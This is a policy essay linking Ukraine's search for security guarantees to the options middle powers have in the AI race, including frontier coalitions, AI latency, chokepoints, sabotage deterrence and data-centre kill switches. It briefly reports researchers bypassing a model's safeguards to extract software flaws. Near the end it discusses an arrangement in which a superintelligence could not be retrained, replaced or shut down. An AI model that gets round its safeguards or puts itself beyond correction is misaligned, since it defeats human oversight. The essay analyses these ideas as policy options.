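On the same day in Berlin, the American envoy Jared Kushner said that Trump was open to a guarantee modelled on Article 5. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Open to NATO-Style Security Guarantee for Ukraine, Kushner Says* (2026), he said it would have to serve American interests and form part of a wider package, and admitted that enforcement still needed work. *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* (Zadorozhnyy, 2026) reports that American negotiators have privately ruled out sending troops or setting up bases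 there. One American official said the package could include "support or other measures".

The table shows how the main offers stood in early December 2026.

| Offer | Who would act | When | With what | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyiv Security Compact (2022) | A group of Western states | In peacetime, and more after an attack | Weapons, training, money and sanctions | Each government. They never adopted it as a treaty |
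| Bilateral agreements (from 2024) | Each partner separately | Already in force, with consultations after a new attack | Mainly weapons, training and money | Each partner, by cutting aid or leaving |
| Coalition of the willing | Mostly European states | After a ceasefire | A multinational force and continued military aid | Russia, by refusing a ceasefire, and national parliaments |
| American "Article 5-style" guarantee | The United States and perhaps others | After a peace deal | Unspecified, but no American troops or bases in Ukraine | Trump, Congress and Russia |
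| NATO membership | All allies | After Ukraine joins | Whatever each ally considers necessary, using NATO's joint command | Any single ally |

The American proposal has the most obstacles. Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, think Ukraine could lose the guarantee because it needs the approval of Congress, Russia and Trump, as well as an agreement on European security as a whole (24 Kanal, a Ukrainian broadcaster, summarised their assessment). A vote in Congress would bind the United States more firmly than anything Ukraine received in 1994, but Russia's approval is a more serious problem. Kushner believes that Russian officials have become comfortable with the idea, but Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, has rejected any form of "quasi-membership" of NATO for Ukraine. As Zadorozhnyy points out, Russia may refuse guarantees that are strong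 enough for Ukraine.

*Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Kushner has also said any guarantee must be unlikely ever to be used. Every government that gives a guarantee hopes it will never be used. The guarantor can make that unlikely by deterring the attacker, which requires forces and plans, or by setting conditions so narrow that the promise hardly ever applies. Ruling out troops and bases makes it more likely that the guarantor will rely on narrow conditions.

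Kushner argues that Washington cannot be more specific than NATO itself. That is fair as regards the wording of Article 5, but NATO also has a joint command, war plans and troops in place. Ukraine's ambassador to NATO, Alyona Hetmanchuk, wants any guarantee to include all three. Rose Gottemoeller, a former NATO deputy secretary general, said the American offer would be effectively meaningless until negotiators explained it, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *NATO allies conflicted over U.S. proposal on Ukraine security guarantees* (2026). Six NATO diplomats feared that a weak response to a new attack on Ukraine would also damage confidence in Article 5.

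Experts disagree about whether the proposal can be saved. The former American ambassador Daniel Fried (2026), in *The Disconnect in Kushner’s “Article 5-Like” Security Offer for Ukraine*, thinks the outline could work but that the administration's actions are undermining it. Kavanagh (2026), in *US security guarantees for Ukraine are a dangerous illusion*, is more pessimistic. Her scepticism is understandable, because the United States has refused to fight Russia for Ukraine throughout the war, and Putin has little reason to think that signing a guarantee would change that.

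A guarantee can be credible even if the protected country limits foreign forces on its soil. Sarotte, a historian of NATO enlargement, points to Norway, which joined NATO with full Article 5 protection but chose to restrict foreign bases and nuclear weapons. Norway can drop these limits if the threat grows, which gives Russia a reason for restraint. Ukraine could not freely drop limits written into a peace deal with Russia.

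The order of events matters as much as the wording. Russia wants Ukraine to leave the heavily fortified part of Donbas it still holds, and Zelenskyy says Washington has offered NATO membership in exchange for withdrawing. Ukraine would be giving up land that would help it in a future war, as Finland feared doing in 1939. If it withdrew before the allies ratified its membership, it would be making an immediate concession in return for a promise of later protection, as it did in 1994. Ratification and the arrival of foreign troops before any withdrawal would reduce that risk. Soldatenko adds that once the fighting has definitely ended, Ukraine may lose its present legal grounds for leaving the NPT, and with them another source of bargaining power.

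By 1 December Zelenskyy was more hopeful, saying that the American and European sides had jointly confirmed "specific options" for guarantees (Basmat, 2026, *Security guarantees 'taking on more concrete form,' Zelensky says*). Three days later, American, European and Ukrainian negotiators reviewed the guarantees and urged Russia to agree on a date for talks (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *E5/NATO/EU/Ukraine Statement on Today's Ukraine Peace and Security Consultation*).

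Zelenskyy has endorsed extending Britain's nuclear deterrent to Ukraine after the war, warning that without a "concrete" deterrent "Putin will come again" (Doluda, 2026, *Zelensky endorses extending UK's nuclear deterrent to Ukraine as post-war guarantee*). Britain could provide this protection without sending an army, and its submarines would be hard for Russia to destroy. But Russia would have to believe that a British prime minister would risk a nuclear attack on London to defend Kharkiv.

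## What smaller states are advised to hold on to in the AI race

Some writers on artificial intelligence draw a wider lesson from Ukraine's search for a "concrete" deterrent. They compare a country without powerful AI of its own to Ukraine after it gave up its nuclear weapons. They argue that great powers keep their promises only to states that can hurt them, so a middle power, meaning a state with real resources that is neither the United States nor China, should keep some means of hurting a great power that mistreats it. The obvious candidate is frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time.

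Scholarly work rarely makes an explicit comparison between Ukraine's disarmament and AI. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They mostly discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency, the NPT, Cold War deterrence and the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Her account of them does not mention Ukraine's disarmament. Most advice to middle powers rests on looser nuclear comparisons, or on none. Hatz thinks nuclear comparisons can be useful even where the technologies differ, because working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is informative.

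People who compare AI with Ukraine's disarmament also tend to overlook that Moscow controlled the launch codes. The closest AI equivalent to Ukraine in 1991 is a country whose army and ministries run on a foreign model that its owner can alter or switch off. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* gives an older example of this kind of dependence. France sold India Rafale fighter jets but withheld the source code for the radar and mission computer, so India needs French permission to add its own weapons. A government that learned from Ukraine's experience would care more about who can turn off its AI than about how much AI it has on its soil.

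### Building a frontier model

The most ambitious advice comes from *The Moonshot* (2026), by Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment. He wrote it just after the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model. He argues that if frontier AI gives its owners a decisive economic and military advantage and the United States is too erratic to rely on, a country without frontier systems of its own is "at the mercy of those who build, own, and control them".

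No middle power could afford such a system alone, so he proposes a coalition of the European Union, Canada and Australia that would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea. The coalition would set up a company that worked like an American AI lab but got most of its money from governments. He estimates the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years but says only the order of magnitude is reliable.

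| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres to house them | $275–300 billion |
| Cheaper electricity and other payments to keep voters on side | $80 billion |
| Staff, including pay high enough to attract researchers from American labs | $65 billion |
| Buying the useful parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power until the data centres are ready | $25 billion |
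| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The total is about half a percent of the three founding members' combined economic output over those years, so money is not the main obstacle. Like a nuclear weapons programme, the project would have to survive while it was being built. Leicht thinks it could produce a frontier model about two years after launch if all went well. During that time the United States could refuse to sell it chips, or offer individual members a better deal to leave.

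Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", under which the coalition would stop supplying the Dutch chipmaking machines and other materials that American AI companies need if Washington stopped chip sales to the project. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, would then have a strong reason to lobby for the sales to continue. North Korea's artillery similarly protected its nuclear programme by threatening Seoul.

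The North Korean case also suggests an objection. If the coalition's hold on the chip supply is strong enough to protect the project, it may be strong enough to secure access to American models directly, without spending $500 billion. Leicht admits that using this leverage to protect the project leaves less of it for securing access. He argues that the coalition would be asking for something modest, since Americans who expected the project to fail would see little harm in selling it chips. Getting chips this way could work at first, but it would get harder if the project began to succeed.

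Leicht doubts that any of this will happen. He says readers can treat the essay as either a plan or proof that the plan would never work, and he expects governments to settle for managing their dependence. Four months earlier, in *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) had advised middle powers to compete in adapting frontier AI to their economies and governments. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* gives similar advice, warning that a country that shuts itself off from the best systems in the name of sovereignty will end up depending on countries that use them.

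### AI latency

In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) recommend that Europe develop "AI latency", the ability to build a good enough model quickly in a crisis. They present this as a middle course between building everything and buying everything. They consider a fully European set of digital technologies unrealistic, citing an estimate that it would take $300 billion and ten years of investment. But a Europe that only adopted foreign AI would have nothing to fall back on if it lost access. They take the idea from nuclear latency, using Japan as their example.

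Their plan has five elements:

- A permanent programme to adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and to distil them, which means training a model on a stronger one's output.
- Shared datasets and enough computing power on European soil for serious training.
- Experts in every stage of building a model, so that the knowledge does not sit only with foreign suppliers.
- Governments that buy open-source systems and practise switching from one supplier to another.
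- An agreed threshold for starting a crash programme, which the two writers compare to NATO's Article 5.

Some want a group of willing countries to begin without waiting for all of Europe. Singapore's SEA-LION programme shows that a small state can adapt American and Chinese open models to the languages of its region, South-East Asia.

The threshold may be the hardest part to agree on. An outright ban on exports to Europe would be easy to recognise, but a supplier could also raise prices, delay new versions or withhold one capability at a time. Governments that depended on American protection would have reason to call each step a commercial dispute.

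Leicht has a more basic objection to any model that stays a few months behind the frontier. If the United States keeps the best systems to itself and they are decisive, a second-best model is little help. If other countries can get access to those systems, importing them is cheaper than building one. Followers may also fall further behind, because a lab's own AI agents speed up its research and outsiders can't copy a system they can't use.

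This dilemma leaves out the cases in between. A country might lose access for only a month, or only for military use, and most of what a tax office or hospital does with AI doesn't need the best model. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, observes that many governments have not yet worked out which of their uses need frontier AI and which could run on something "good enough". AI latency is worth having for the uses that don't need frontier AI. It would help much less against an enemy with far better cyberweapons.

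### Chokepoints and other leverage

A country can also try to make itself hard to replace, a strategy that the World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* recommends to nearly every country. Its best example is the Netherlands, which trains no frontier models but is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine costs about $380 million and depends on optics and lasers from two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf respectively. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the leading chips, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung supply most of the fast memory. China has spent about $150 billion, partly on trying to copy the Dutch technology, and is still several generations behind.

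This kind of leverage resembles Ukraine's bargaining power in the early 1990s, when others needed its consent to remove the warheads. A chokepoint is better than a warhead in one respect, because the supplier can stop supplying later if the other side breaks its word. Chipmakers keep needing new machines, spare parts and repairs, whereas Ukraine could hand over each warhead only once.

But the Stanford memo calls leverage a possible "depreciating asset", because a country may be able to use it only once before its customers find other suppliers. The summary of an interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, urges governments to screen foreign investment strictly, because American investors have seen the future value of some factories before the countries that own them did. It also warns that the United States will rebuild this capacity at home if foreign manufacturers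 do not modernise. The Dutch position also has a weakness, because ASML builds the light source for its most advanced machines in California.

Taiwan's "silicon shield" is the idea that the world's need for its chips protects it from China. An invasion would cut off China's own supply of chips, and the United States would have a large stake in preventing an invasion. Global Voices' *Chipmaker giant TSMC's USD 100 billion U.S. investment deal unnerves many Taiwanese* (2025) reports that Taiwan makes roughly 90 percent of the most advanced chips. It also says that Taiwanese people grew more anxious about the shield in March 2025, when Washington suspended aid to Ukraine and TSMC announced that it would invest another $100 billion in American plants.

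The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* suggests that such investment could strengthen the shield by tying American companies more closely to Taiwanese ones. Taiwanese firms promised a further $250 billion in January 2026. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) denies that the shield exists. It argues that the United States would help Taiwan because of the island's location, even if its economy were the size of Guam's, and cites Washington's support for Taiwan when it was a dictatorship as evidence. If that is right, moving factories to Arizona matters less than many Taiwanese fear. China's calculation could still change, because an invader that wanted the island for its location would lose less by destroying factories the world no longer needed.

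In 2026, the research group Forethought published the longest list of sources of leverage. The group assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and that middle powers will by default fall far behind. It advises middle powers to host data centres for American labs instead of building their own frontier models, use American AI so widely that cutting them off becomes expensive, buy shares in the labs, and build up their own factories and robots. It also advises them to be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if Washington refuses them access.

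Forethought takes the option of turning to China seriously because a country's threat to stop cooperating with the United States is empty if it has no alternative partner. Making that threat would be dangerous for Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, because American protection keeps China from coercing them. European governments could make it more easily, but they would be threatening the country that protects them from Russia.

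The list also includes maintaining a second-strike capability, to give middle powers more leverage when they demand that superintelligence be designed to refuse to overpower them. Of the countries and regions Forethought has in mind, only Britain and France have nuclear weapons. Britain's submarines carry American-built missiles from a stock it shares with the US Navy, which makes them hard to use as leverage against Washington. France has its own missiles, but even a French president would find it hard to convince anyone that he would risk the destruction of Paris over access to an AI system. The threat becomes plausible only if France's independence is at stake.

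### How far the parallel with nuclear weapons holds

Nuclear weapons keep much of their value when a rival has more of them, as Gallois argued for France, but an AI model's value depends much more on what others have. Leicht thinks reaching the frontier would help the coalition "for about three months" unless it kept spending. Ukraine's warheads would have aged too, but over five to ten years. A state that wants AI as a deterrent has to keep up with the leaders indefinitely, whereas nuclear weapons were supposed to let weak states avoid that kind of race.

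Having an AI model also doesn't threaten an attacker with any particular punishment. Everyone knows roughly what a nuclear warhead would do to a city, so an attacker can weigh the loss in advance. A state with a strong model might be able to shut down an enemy's power grid, but it cannot prove this without revealing the flaw it would use, which the enemy can then fix. AI could help a state build weapons that do threaten a definite loss, such as large numbers of drones, but the deterrent would then be the weapons rather than the model.

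AI's civilian uses further weaken the parallel with nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* stresses that AI is useful in every part of the economy and that anyone can copy and modify many advanced models. Warheads produce no income, so a government can give them up without its people noticing, but a country that gave up AI would keep losing economic benefits. National AI is therefore easier to justify to taxpayers than a bomb, and cutting off a country's access to AI can be a weapon.

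Defenders of the analogy can reply that an AI capability only needs to deter a supplier from cutting off access. According to the Stanford memo, governments increasingly see AI sovereignty as such a deterrent. Unlike a nuclear threat, it works mainly by reducing what the other side would gain. Suppose that by cutting off a country with no substitute, a supplier would gain bargaining power worth 10 and lose sales and goodwill worth 3, leaving it better off. If the country had a fallback that covered 80 percent of its needs, the bargaining power would be worth only 2, and the supplier would lose more than it gained.

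This is the strongest argument for AI latency, which doesn't require parity with the leaders. But the argument assumes that the supplier is thinking about the country at all. Leicht says the American government acted against Fable 5 for domestic reasons and did not seriously consider the effect on allies. Deterrence doesn't work on a government that isn't weighing the consequences, though a fallback still reduces the damage.

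### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies deterrence to AI more directly. It describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after being hit first. But MAIM relies on preventive attack instead of retaliation, because it may be too late to act once a rival has succeeded.

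In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy breaks the argument into three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He thinks there is a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that China would carry out attacks serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three premises hold.

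Critics have attacked each step. No clear line separates ordinary AI progress from a bid for dominance, so a leader could add computing power gradually without ever giving an obvious reason to strike. The leader could also move its data centres underground or spread its training over many sites. China might hold back because it expected to catch up or feared retaliation. Delaney also records the replies that NATO deters Russian aircraft without saying exactly which intrusion it would shoot down, and that a saboteur could start with small cyberattacks to show where its limits are.

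Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM should want data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and should not want the strongest possible cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to see inside and interfere. People who would prefer the United States to race ahead should want the opposite.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote with superpowers in mind, and they list "small pariah states" among the rogue actors that should not get dangerous AI. A small state could still carry out the milder attacks on Delaney's list, such as hacking a training run or paying criminals to cut a data centre's cables. Ukraine's 2025 drone raid on Russian bombers shows how much damage a weaker country can do to valuable, fragile targets.

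It is more doubtful whether such a state could deter anyone. Ukraine was already at war with Russia, so it had little more to fear from provoking it. But in the earlier formula for preventive attacks, a small state at peace would face a very high cost, C, because the victim could retaliate almost freely. The share of the danger it could prevent, d, would be low, since damaging a few buildings would only briefly delay a company with many data centres. Delaney's last premise also depends on the leader fearing a world war, and a quarrel with a country that has neither nuclear weapons nor a powerful ally doesn't carry that risk.

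A small state would also have trouble knowing when to act. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, notes that American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters. It expects no comparable signal when someone first builds superintelligence. A small state's intelligence service would probably miss the moment, since even large ones might.

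Middle powers might do better by acting together. Eva B proposes a treaty under which they would try to stop anyone, including superpowers, from developing superintelligence. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and refuse to import non-members' AI services. Trade restrictions are much less likely than sabotage to start a war, but they work only if the few countries that control important chokepoints join the treaty and stay in it.

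Forethought suggests that allies could keep supplying chips to the United States in exchange for access to frontier AI, and ask for "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if that access stopped. This would solve a commitment problem, since a United States with superintelligence might no longer need its allies and could drop the deal. But the United States would have to give foreign governments the power to wreck its most valuable industry, and Forethought expects this to become thinkable only after the world fully understands the stakes.

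### Whether AI could disarm a small arsenal

A rival's AI might make a state's existing nuclear weapons useless as a deterrent. In the earlier model, twenty weapons deterred an attack when each had a 10 percent chance, s, of surviving and reaching its target. If better sensors and defences cut s to 1 percent, the attacker's expected loss falls from 1.76G to 0.36G, less than its gain of G, and deterrence fails. The defender would then need 69 weapons to deter the attack, instead of seven. Pakistan has more than 69 and North Korea slightly fewer, though the real values of s are unknown.

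Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a country with a lead in AI could be able to disarm a nuclear rival by the mid-2030s. He argues that this has always been physically possible but far too expensive, and that AI could make the weapons much cheaper by doing most of the design, testing and paperwork. Radar satellites could follow mobile launchers and spot the faint wakes of moving submarines. Satellites with lasers could detect submarines down to about 200 metres, and underwater drones could then trail them. Very accurate missiles with small warheads could destroy silos while killing perhaps tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might make leaders more willing to attack.

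Missile defence would have to stop whatever survived. Pimpale uses the example of a $1 million missile that takes a $10 million interceptor to stop, so the defender goes bankrupt first. The advantage would reverse if AI cut the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000, but he forecasts savings of about tenfold, which would only make the two prices equal.

An online essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, explains why one interceptor per missile is also far too few. Interceptors in orbit are usually over the wrong part of the world, so the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to be reasonably sure of destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18. Stopping twenty such missiles at once would cost about $320 billion at $10 million per interceptor, but only $3.2 billion at $100,000, which the United States could easily afford. A superpower can accept needing so many interceptors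 per missile against an arsenal of twenty, but not against one of several hundred. Pimpale's prices are only illustrations, but this is a serious problem for small nuclear states.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, are more sceptical that AI could defeat a second strike. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on global risks, they described three ways to do so: destroying the weapons, disabling the command network and intercepting the missiles. They think all three will remain very hard. To find submarines, an attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide, as a British and a French one did in 2009. The defender can also jam sensors or play recorded submarine noise through underwater loudspeakers.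 The Modern War Institute adds that AI could help the side hiding as much as the side searching, for example by running fleets of drones that imitate submarines.

Their most persuasive point is that leaders may not trust AI enough to attack. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. In the model, such doubts deter an attacker only if it has enough to lose. Suppose it is 90 percent sure that its system will find all twenty weapons, and that otherwise s stays at 10 percent. If losing a city is ten times as bad as the prize is good, the attacker's expected loss is only 0.18G, so it attacks. If losing a city is a hundred times as bad, the expected loss is 1.76G and it holds back. The doubts therefore protect a small state best when the attacker wants something minor from it.

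These arguments also fit large arsenals better than small ones. The submarines Winter-Levy describes can carry as many as 200 warheads each, and the United States and Russia have many such submarines. Britain normally has one at sea. Pakistan and North Korea rely mainly on land-based launchers, in much smaller areas than Russia or China can use. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that even a large AI lead probably would not let the United States disarm China, but that small nuclear states would be much easier to overpower. They have fewer warheads for a defence to stop, and many depend on larger countries for food, fuel or trade. The essay concludes that an arsenal mostly gives a state time, which is of little use if the state cannot develop or obtain advanced AI before that time runs out.

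Disrupting a small state's command network might be easier than finding its weapons, because it has fewer leaders and communication links to attack. North Korea seems to have planned for this, declaring in 2022 that if an attack endangered its command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". Such a rule makes killing the leadership less attractive to an attacker, but a false alarm or a hacked sensor could then start a nuclear war.

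The danger depends heavily on who the rival is. North Korea faces the United States, which leads in AI, and India faces China, which is not far behind. Pakistan's main rival, India, is not among the leaders. Russia is not among them either, and according to the essay it has almost no ability to compete in AI on its own. A small nuclear state that feared Russia would have less reason to worry about an AI-guided first strike, unless China gave Russia the chips and models to attempt one.

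## Promises of access and restraint between states in the AI race

A country without frontier AI depends on what the leading states do with theirs. Writers who cite Ukraine in this debate warn that promises from those states will fail when they matter most. The warning covers promises to share AI, not to use it against others, and not to build its most dangerous forms. A promise to share AI resembles the positive assurances Ukraine received in 1994, and a promise not to use it against others resembles the negative ones. A promise not to build superintelligence is more like Ukraine's own promise to give up its warheads, which it kept.

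### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of a new AI model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for finding and fixing weaknesses in software. Three days later the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

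Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order may have been aimed less at foreign users than at Anthropic, which President Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company".

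The Commerce Department used a type of private letter that requires one company, with immediate effect, to get a licence to export something. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from countries such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to citizens of every allied state.

It is also unclear whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. American rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But Fable's users only receive replies to their prompts and never see the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The department could argue that a foreign laboratory might train its own model on enough of those replies. Lawfare considered the legal framework plausible at first sight. Legion Legaltech, a company, challenged the order in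 court on 23 June. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to.

US export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models alarmed allied governments. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said, "It is never a good idea to have one option" (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). The European Commission said the controls should not discriminate against Europeans (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes calls for AI sovereignty from politicians who agree on little else, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands.

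The complaints do not seem to have influenced Washington much. European leaders met Trump and Anthropic's chief executive at a G7 summit that week, but *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, reports that they did not discuss the order. Leicht told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some uses, but he thought no country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider.

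Anthropic and the US government settled the matter between themselves. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June the government lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models. Foreign organisations that had used Mythos 5 had to wait longer, because the first approvals went to American ones.

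The United States had never promised its allies these models, so it broke no promise to them in June. The episode is weak evidence that assurances fail, but it shows what dependence is like without one. Ukraine could at least call for consultations under the Budapest Memorandum, whereas the allies had no such right. A contract with Anthropic would not have helped them, because the company had to obey its own government. Microsoft has promised its European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend their services. A company can offer little more than that, but a lawsuit could easily outlast a 19-day interruption.

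A government could promise more than a company can. It could promise to give allies advance notice, consult them before cutting off a model, or exempt hospitals and other essential users. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that Lutnick's second letter named the organisations that no longer needed a licence, which shows that exemptions are practical. Such promises would not hold in a serious quarrel, but they could prevent Washington from cutting off access again without considering its allies.

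### The Vassal's Wager and control over data centres

A middle power could side with one superpower in the AI race, a strategy critics call the "Vassal's Wager". It would be betting that the superpower will win, keep control of the superintelligence it builds, and then respect its weaker ally's sovereignty. If the middle power put the chances of these at 60, 80 and 70 percent, the wager would have only about a one-in-three chance of succeeding.

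There is a reasonable case for the last of these bets. The United States could have overrun Canada at any time in the past century and has not. But it has gained a great deal from Canadian trade, bases and cooperation. A country whose AI could do most of the world's work might need its neighbours less, so its past restraint may not predict how it would behave.

Forethought suggests kill switches to improve the odds that a deal trading chips for access to frontier AI would hold. Allies that had supplied the chips could destroy American data centres if the United States gained superintelligence and dropped the deal. Forethought credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and mentions a variant in which the data centres are somewhere easy to attack, such as in space.

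The June order suggests that a kill switch has the same weakness as a small nuclear arsenal facing a limited attack. The United States could restrict access step by step without ever doing enough to make the allies use the switch. It would have been absurd, for example, for Canada or France to destroy data centres worth many billions of dollars over a 19-day suspension that also affected Americans.

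*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) identifies further problems with similar devices. The United States could build new data centres without switches, or use its AI to disable the existing switches. An enemy could forge evidence of a breach to trick the allies into acting. If five allies each held a switch with a 1 percent yearly risk of an accident or a successful hack, the combined risk would be nearly 5 percent a year. Requiring all five to agree would make an accident much less likely, but the United States could then block any response by winning over one of them.

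Patell and Guest discuss a milder arrangement, in which the United States keeps many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and uses them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if Washington broke its promises. The host's position would be rather like Ukraine's in 1992, when Ukrainians guarded warheads that only Moscow could launch. Custody let Ukraine obstruct and bargain, and it would let the host do the same. The host could not run the American model unless it also had the weights.

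### Promising not to use AI against others

Patell works at GovAI, a research group on AI governance, and Guest at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They mainly discuss how the United States could reassure its rivals. They consider a scenario in which AI gives the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could get its way in every area of power indefinitely. They think this may not be possible, but fear of it could lead a rival to attack first. The United States would therefore have a selfish reason to promise not to threaten other states' survival.

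Two of the problems with such promises also undermined the Budapest Memorandum. A promise may not hold once the balance of power changes, and that balance changed as Russia recovered from its decline in the 1990s. The intentions behind a promise may also change, as they did between Yeltsin and Putin. A decisive advantage in AI could make both problems much worse, because no government has ever held that much power and nobody knows how leaders would behave with it.

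The two researchers extend Fearon's theory of costly promises to cover four kinds of cost.

| Kind of cost | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, which costs something only if the state breaks its word | A public pledge | A dominant state may care little about its reputation |
| Sunk cost, which the state pays now whatever it does later | Expensive preparations | An aggressive state would pay it too |
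| Instalment cost, which the state keeps paying whatever it does | Upkeep of a foreign base | The same |
| Reducible cost, which the state recovers by keeping its word | Assets that a third party holds | The assets may be worth less than the gains from cheating |

Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by crushing a rival. If it would lose 30 in reputation by breaking a pledge, it still comes out 70 ahead. Spending 30 in advance restrains it even less, because that money is gone whether or not it attacks, so attacking still leaves it 100 better off than not attacking. The rival also learns nothing from the spending, because an aggressive government has at least as much reason as a peaceful one to avoid being attacked before its AI is ready.

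In the hardest case Patell and Guest consider, the rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it. They think the measures they describe probably could not fully reassure such a rival, though a combination of major policy changes and technical breakthroughs might make a promise credible.

Real governments would be less certain, which makes them easier to reassure. Suppose a rival would lose 100 units if the United States crushed it and 30 in a war to prevent that. In the hardest case, the rival is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, and it attacks unless it is persuaded that the chance of the United States using that advantage is below 30 percent. If the rival sees only an even chance that the United States will gain the advantage, it holds back as long as it puts the chance of use below 60 percent. A package of fairly weak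 measures might be enough to persuade it of that.

Some of these measures would be possible soon. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more oversight of secret AI weapons programmes and a stronger role in decisions to use force. A law on the use of force would need careful wording. One earlier war powers bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by AI systems might involve no troops and be over sooner. AI companies could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. But present training methods do not reliably make a model follow its specification, and anyone with the weights can cheaply undo much of that training.

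A stronger approach would be to make an attack impossible, for instance by building AI that lacks the necessary abilities or always refuses to help. Foreign governments would then have to check that every American system they knew about had these limits and that no secret system existed. They would also have to worry that a harmless-looking system might invent a weapon or help build a successor without the limits.

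Patell and Guest also suggest more speculative mechanisms, such as a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. A simpler version would be a missile that disables itself when it enters a particular country's airspace. Another mechanism would lock or destroy important American assets if the United States strikes first. The nearest precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back, but not to block them. Under the Budapest Memorandum, by contrast, Russia could use its veto to block help for Ukraine.

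The United States would restrain itself mainly to avoid a war with a powerful rival, so small states, which cannot threaten such a war, also have less to bargain with. They would benefit most from measures that protect every country, such as a rule built into American military AI against violating any state's sovereignty.

Forethought hopes middle powers can eventually secure a promise that a US superintelligence will refuse to crush them. It acknowledges that the promise would be binding only if the United States could no longer retrain the AI, replace it or destroy the data centres it ran on. That would mean permanently giving an AI control over much of the government and armed forces, which many Americans would consider insane. Checking the promise would be more like predicting who would win a civil war than inspecting software. Forethought suggests starting with smaller demands, such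 as asking the United States to publish the specifications of AI that its government uses.

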